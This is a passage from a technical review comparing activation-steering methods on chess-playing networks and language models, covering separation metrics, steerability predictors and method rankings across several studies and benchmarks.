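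A trained classifier could still separate the examples in datasets where steering worked poorly, because it could choose a better direction than the line between the averages. High probe accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a simple steering vector will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a similar result in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where a probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer but steering at early layers had no effect.

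A better predictor in that study was how often the logit lens gave the correct word from an intermediate activation. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect, depending on the model. Researchers can't apply the measure directly to a chess board, because "my pawn on c2" isn't a token the network can output.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared separation with steerability in six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

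SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the steering vector, the difference between the two groups' average activations. Tr Σ₊ and Tr Σ₋ are the groups' variances, summed over all the numbers in the activation.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 0) for positive examples and (1, 0) for negative ones. The difference between the averages is μ = (2, 0), so ‖μ‖² = 4. If each number has a variance of 0.5 within each group, the ratio is 4 / (1 + 1) = 2. If each has a variance of 4, the ratio is 4 / (8 + 8) = 0.25. The averages are equally far apart in both cases, but the groups overlap heavily when the variance is larger.

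The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models, where each data point is one dataset at one layer. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation. Some of this may be automatic. Bhattarai and Alhanai added each vector at its natural length, so a longer μ raises the ratio and also gives a bigger push at the same multiplier. For the 26 personality datasets, they also report how well the squared distance ‖μ‖² predicts steerability by itself:

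| Model | Correlation for ‖μ‖² alone | Correlation for SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Distance alone predicts steerability fairly well in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models it has almost no linear relationship with steerability, although the rank correlations are higher (0.49 and 0.44). The ratio's success in the Llama models must therefore come largely from accounting for the spread.

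To test what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from a known direction plus 20 to 120 other features, then built a steering vector from 400 pairs. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched the true direction, and almost no correlation with the maximum overlap allowed between feature directions. This suggests that a high ratio indicates that averaging has found the right direction, but gives little information about how much the feature directions overlap.

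But the artificial test was easier than real steering. Within each setup, the researchers varied only the random seed and the gap between the two groups, and a wider gap raises both the ratio and the match. They also drew the other features from the same distribution for both groups, so only the target differed systematically. Chess-GPT's skill vector could have a high ratio and still mix skill with the kinds of positions that strong players reach.

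### Why one study found no link

Bas and Novak found no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a correlation as strong as 0.7 would have shown up even in a sample this small.

A more likely explanation is that they used a different measure. They took the distance between the averages without dividing by the spread, and they used the same Llama 3.1 model in which distance alone had a linear correlation of −0.03. They also describe their measure as the difference in trait scores between positive and negative training examples. If they calculated that, they didn't measure separation in activation space.

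Distance is especially misleading when there are few examples. The average of n independent, noisy differences has an expected squared length of

‖δ‖² + V/n

where δ is the true difference and V is the total variance of a single difference. A vector can therefore be long just because the data are noisy. Bas and Novak found that distances shrank as they added examples while steering improved, which fits this formula.

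They also measured success differently, using a judge's scores for written answers, whereas Bhattarai and Alhanai used steerability. A model that already shows a trait gets a high score from the judge even if the vector does little. Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested only multiple-choice questions, and separation may predict a model's choice between fixed answers better than it predicts what the model writes.

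### Exact labels and mixed labels

A researcher's labels can lower separation even if the model represents every concept cleanly. Suppose one label covers n features, each accounting for the same share of the example pairs, and their directions have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The steering vector is then the average of the n directions, and its cosine similarity with any single pair's difference is 1/√n, or 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four.

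The value of n is 1 for piece positions. The label "my pawn on c2" describes a single variable, and a program assigns it without error. The network needs that variable to predict legal moves.

Ratings are a looser fit. Lichess records them exactly, but a strong player can have a bad game. Karvonen also created some of the separation himself by leaving out players rated between 1550 and 2050. If a probe's scores for two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same spread, its accuracy and d′ are related by

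accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The skill probe's accuracy of 90.5% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6. For comparison, 99.6% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question would correspond to about 5.3. The skill vector itself may separate the groups less well than the probe, since Karvonen trained the probe specifically to tell them apart.

Honesty and truth are much harder to label. Bhattarai and Alhanai's truthfulness datasets cover claims that are true by definition, by logic, by observation, by common moral judgement, or within a work of fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". There is no obvious reason for a model to represent all of these with one feature. Labelling honesty has a further problem, because a model's false statement may be role-play or a mistake rather than a lie.

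The objection about narrow domains therefore combines the problem of overlapping concepts inside a model with the problem of mixed labels. Better examples could fix the labels, but they can't reduce the overlap.

Comparisons can be confounded in chess too, even though the labels are exact. Positions with a pawn still on c2 come earlier in the game, on average, than positions without one, so the difference between their average activations would also encode the stage of the game. Karvonen took his board directions from trained probes, which can partly correct for this.

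### Testing the objection

If the objection is right, chess vectors should have higher separation than vectors for language, and chess concepts with low separation should steer badly. No published study appears to have measured either. Karvonen reports the accuracy of his probes but not agreement, d′ or a signal-to-noise ratio. Piece positions are probably unusually easy to separate, because probes identify them so accurately and the labels fit so well, but the case is weaker for skill.

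Jiao and colleagues probed and steered Maia-2 concept by concept, so they already have the data for a first test. At the lowest ratings, steering raised the standard deviation of best-move accuracy between concepts from 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points, so it helped with some concepts more than others. Comparing each concept's probe accuracy with its improvement would show whether the two are correlated. But probe accuracy is only a rough measure of how separable a concept is, and the steering used features from a sparse autoencoder, not differences between averages.

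The signal-to-noise ratio would be a poor way to compare chess with language. Imagine a network that gives each of the 64 squares its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, with each square independently occupied half the time. A probe could read every square perfectly. But the ratio counts variation in the other 63 squares as noise, so for a single square it would be only

1 / (2 × 63 × 0.25) ≈ 0.03

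d′ avoids this problem because it counts only variation along the steering direction.

Piece positions don't allow a good test within chess because they are all about equally easy to separate. In the larger network, the F1 scores for the 12 kinds of piece range only from 0.983 to 0.998. Player ratings offer much more variation. Researchers could build three skill vectors, one each from players 100, 300 and 500 points apart, scale them to the same length, and test them in the same games. A smaller rating gap should lower the separation without changing the network or the domain.

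They could then rebuild each vector from more games, which reduces the noise in the vector but not the overlap between the groups. If the 100-point vector eventually steered as well as the 500-point one, separation would matter mainly because it makes the right direction easier to find, and low separation in a language model would be a reason to collect more examples. If the 100-point vector still steered badly, more data alone would probably not help with poorly separated concepts in language models.

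To test the effect of crowding separately, researchers could train networks of the same size on the same chess games plus increasing amounts of ordinary text, then measure d′ and the success of board edits in each. If both fell as the amount of text grew, the narrow domain would explain part of chess steering's success. If both held steady, a network could learn a good deal of language while its board representation remained editable.

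## Do the steering methods that do best on chess also do best on language models?

Chess could help researchers choose between steering methods even if those methods have much weaker effects in language models, as long as the methods rank in the same order in both. Karvonen's smaller network took 72 hours to train on one consumer graphics card, and a program can grade every move it plays, so researchers can try a new method on chess with little computing power or human effort. Whether the ranking carries over to language models is therefore a separate test of generalization from whether the effects stay as strong.

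This test needs several methods, because two methods would rank in the same order in both settings half the time by chance. With five methods, the probability of that is 1 in 120.

### Two ways to build a skill vector

Karvonen built skill vectors for Chess-GPT in two ways. One was the contrastive vector behind his main results. For the other, he took the skill probe's direction for strong players and subtracted its direction for weak ones. He tested raising skill after 20 random moves and lowering it from the normal starting position. The figures are win rates in percent:

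| Network | Aim | No vector | Contrastive vector | Probe vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Raise skill | 16.7 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| 8 layers | Raise skill | 15.7 | 31.3 | 24.7 |
| 16 layers | Lower skill | 69.6 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| 8 layers | Lower skill | 49.6 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Contrastive vectors raised skill more than probe vectors in both of Karvonen's networks, but the one-point gap in the larger network is within the sampling error (about ±1.9 points if each figure comes from 5,000 games). In his results, probe vectors cut the win rate further when the aim was to lower skill, although he writes that contrastive vectors did better in all his skill tests. The larger drop doesn't make probe vectors better skill vectors, since general damage to the network also lowers the win rate.

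Karvonen also applied the contrastive vector to more layers than the probe vector in all four comparisons, and did not search exhaustively for the best settings. These choices may explain some of the gap in the smaller network.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders on board games

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders indirectly, for example by how well they reproduce activations with few active features. In chess the board is known, so Karvonen and several co-authors could check the features directly in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They measured how well the autoencoders' features matched 768 yes-or-no properties of a position, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

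They count a feature as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Their first score, *coverage*, finds the single feature f that best predicts each property g, and averages the results:

coverage = (1/768) Σ_g max_f F1(f, g)

The second score, *board reconstruction*, uses the features together to predict the board. On one set of games, the researchers match each feature to the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when that feature is on. On other games, they predict a property whenever any feature matched to it is on, then calculate F1 for the whole board.

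Suppose one feature is on only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on e4, and another only when there is a knight on f3 and a pawn on d4. Each feature is off for many knights on f3, which lowers coverage, but the two together detect more of those knights than either does alone, which raises reconstruction.

The table shows the best scores from more than 500 autoencoders for each game:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
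|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recover much of the board, but less than linear probes do. The probes have an advantage because researchers train them on the correct answers, while autoencoders learn without labels. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher on the board measures than those with 4,096, though the two sizes looked equally good on the older measures.

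These scores measure how well a feature detects what is on the board, and a feature that does this well may have little effect on the moves the network predicts. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* examined 30 features that the earlier work had rated as perfect detectors of check. Its authors believe that many of them don't affect the network's prediction at the point in the game record where the earlier work scored them.

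Setting all 30 autoencoder features to 30% of their maximum made the network favour "K", the letter that starts a king move, even when the king was safe. It also made the network favour characters that can't occur at that point in a game record. So autoencoder features can steer a chess network, as they did in Maia-2. But when Davis and colleagues compared the two methods directly on board edits, probe directions scored 88% and autoencoder edits scored 41%, the same as with no edit.

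### Vectors built from gradients

Poupart and colleagues proposed a different way to build a steering vector, after showing a case where contrastive methods fail. They trained a small network to cross a grid to a goal by either of two routes, then tried to steer it towards the upper one. The network took the upper route 43% of the time without steering, 41% with a contrastive vector, and 45% and 49% with two more elaborate contrastive methods.

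The network's activations depend only on its current square. At the square where the routes divide, a run that will go up and a run that will go down have the same activation h, so the contrast there is h − h = 0. The activations differ at later squares, but that difference reflects where the network went, not what made it go there.

Their method, *policy gradient steering*, uses the gradient of the chosen action's probability instead. For runs generated by the network itself, the vector is the average over all steps of

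(G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, G is the reward from that step onwards, and b is a baseline for the reward. The gradient ∇_h gives the change in h that would most increase the probability of the action taken. This gradient differs between "up" and "down" even though h is the same. The resulting vector raised use of the upper route to 82%, close to the 86% from fine-tuning.

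Poupart's group demonstrated the failure of contrastive methods only in the gridworld and did not run them on chess. There is reason to expect a different result in Chess-GPT, because its activations also carry information about earlier moves. By turn 25, strong and weak players have made different moves, and the network can use that difference to predict the next one. A language model is closer to the gridworld case just before it answers, because its activation is the same whichever answer follows. Contrastive activation addition avoids this problem by reading the activation at the answer letter, where the paired prompts already differ.

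In chess, Poupart's group compared their method with fine-tuning and two forms of training that use less compute: LoRA, which adjusts the weights, and ReFT, which learns a small change to the activations. They fitted each method separately to three common tactics (forks, pins and skewers) and limited every method to the same overall change in move probabilities. The table shows the gain in the right move's log-probability, first with one adaptation and then with all three together. The number in each network's name is the rating of the players it imitates.

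| Network | ReFT | LoRA | Fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 0.449 / 0.919 | 0.445 / 0.928 | 0.444 / 0.931 | 0.425 / 0.897 |
| Maia-1500 | 0.378 / 0.762 | 0.378 / 0.804 | 0.382 / 0.807 | 0.403 / 0.805 |
| Maia-1900 | 0.428 / 0.933 | 0.414 / 0.917 | 0.412 / 0.911 | 0.418 / 0.928 |

Each tactic improved more with all three vectors than with its own vector alone. But the researchers did not reduce the vectors' total strength when they added them together. If all three partly encode a general preference for tactical moves, using them together is much like using one at a higher strength.

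The ranking of the four methods changes across three versions of the same chess network, so chess results can't be used to predict their ranking in language models. Policy gradient steering gives the largest single gain in Maia-1500 and the smallest in Maia-1100. Its clearest advantage is that it stores only 1,152 numbers for the three tactics, while fine-tuning stores 663,552.

### The order in language models

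The best-known ranking for language models comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was

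3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three was zero. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while a fluent, relevant answer without the concept gets nothing. In a separate test, the methods had to detect whether a text contained the concept, which the researchers scored by AUC.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of ReFT | 0.741 | – |
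| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

On average, prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning methods, the difference of averages, and sparse autoencoders. The order doesn't hold for every concept, and the difference of averages beat the autoencoder feature on about 59% of them. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which autoencoders gave the best trade-off when stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code.

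Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Coverage scores in chess may likewise be poor predictors of which autoencoder steers best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders because its automatically written labels often misdescribed the features. They relabelled features by matching them to tags users had put on posts in question-and-answer forums, then kept the 50 best matches. On topics from several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than it had in AxBench, and it still beat the features. Because they tested only topics for which they had found a good feature, rather than AxBench's 500 concepts, their result shows how well autoencoders can steer when such a feature exists.

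Two benchmarks from 2026 again put prompting ahead, though by different margins. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested goals at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to do so by describing decisions as one's own, and the narrowest to include the word "self-authored". The table shows overall scores from 0 to 4 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, averaged over language features, personality and sentiment:

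| Method | Broad goal | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

For broad goals, a steering vector computed as a simple difference of averages works as well as a prompt. Prompting does better overall, but about nine-tenths of its lead comes from goals that require exact wording, where the vector has almost no effect.

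*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added 11 measures of side effects, including exam scores, bias and willingness to refuse harmful requests. One of the strongest methods came from *Steer Like the LLM*, which found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The method imitates this by varying the strength of its vectors from token to token. In the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, more than prompting did, but the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. No activation method raised the concept score more than prompting without also causing more side effects.

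The ranking of the methods below prompting differs between studies. In AxBench, a vector trained to make the example answers more likely came last, scoring 0.001 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of vector at the same layer and raised the concept score by 0.71, compared with 0.31 for the difference of averages. They used different training examples and steering strengths, which evidently matter enough to reverse the order.

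### Where the orders agree

| Comparison | Chess | Language (AxBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: probe or autoencoder | Probe ahead | Probe ahead |
| Steering: difference of averages or probe | Difference ahead for raising skill | Difference ahead |
| Steering: probe or autoencoder | Probe far ahead for deleting pieces | Autoencoder slightly ahead |
| Steering: ReFT or LoRA | About equal | ReFT ahead |

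The second row is the best evidence that chess can rank steering methods. There is also a general reason why a probe that reads well might steer badly. If two groups of activations have the same bell-shaped spread Σ and their averages differ by μ, the direction that best separates them is proportional to

Σ⁻¹μ

Suppose a concept raises the first of two numbers by 1 and doesn't change the second, while unrelated noise moves both together with a correlation of 0.9. The difference of averages is (1, 0). The best separating direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting most of the second number cancels most of the noise. Steering along that direction also lowers the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.

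The third row contradicts the idea that steering methods rank the same on language models as on chess, but the tasks were very different. Davis and colleagues removed a piece that the network already represented, while Wu and colleagues added a topic unrelated to the instruction. The autoencoder edits may also have been too strong or too weak.

Several comparisons have been made only in chess or only in language models. Karvonen tested contrastive vectors for skill but not for board edits, where he used probe directions. Skill is a broad goal, while deleting the pawn on c2 is a very specific one. If the pattern Xu and colleagues found in language models held in chess, the difference between average activations with and without that pawn would edit the board poorly.

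Poupart's group did not try policy gradient steering on a language model. The nearest equivalent is the vectors that Sinii's group trained with reinforcement learning, but they compared these with full training, not with a difference of averages. On all three language benchmarks, the best trained vectors beat the difference of averages overall. The gridworld results agree, although a gridworld is a different task from chess.

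### Why chess has no exact equivalent of a prompt

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) distinguishes steering from prompting, which changes a model's computation through its input. A prompt to a language model can state the goal, but Chess-GPT reads only moves, so nobody can tell it to play like a grandmaster. A researcher could start the game with moves typical of strong players, but those moves would also change the position.

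Maia-2's rating input avoids that problem, but the network was trained on every setting of that input, whereas a language model's prompt can describe a goal that no one has written down before.

Prompting also benefits because developers train chat models to follow instructions, which Jørgensen and Hansen note can make the comparison seem unfair to steering. In AxBench, prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for steering with the difference of averages stayed at about 0.24. Chess-GPT was not trained to follow instructions, so its results may be a better guide to language models that have only learned to predict text.

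Researchers could train a chess network on game records that begin with the players' ratings, so that a high rating at the start serves as a prompt for stronger play. They could then compare this prompting with fine-tuning on strong players' games and with steering by a contrastive vector, a probe direction or autoencoder features. They would need to tune each method's strength separately and count side effects such as illegal moves.

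Running the same five methods on a language model would produce a second ranking to compare with the one from chess. Two random rankings of five methods would agree on at least nine of the ten pairs only about 4% of the time. The agreement between chess and language could also be judged against the agreement between different language benchmarks, since chess can hardly predict a ranking that changes from one language benchmark to the next.
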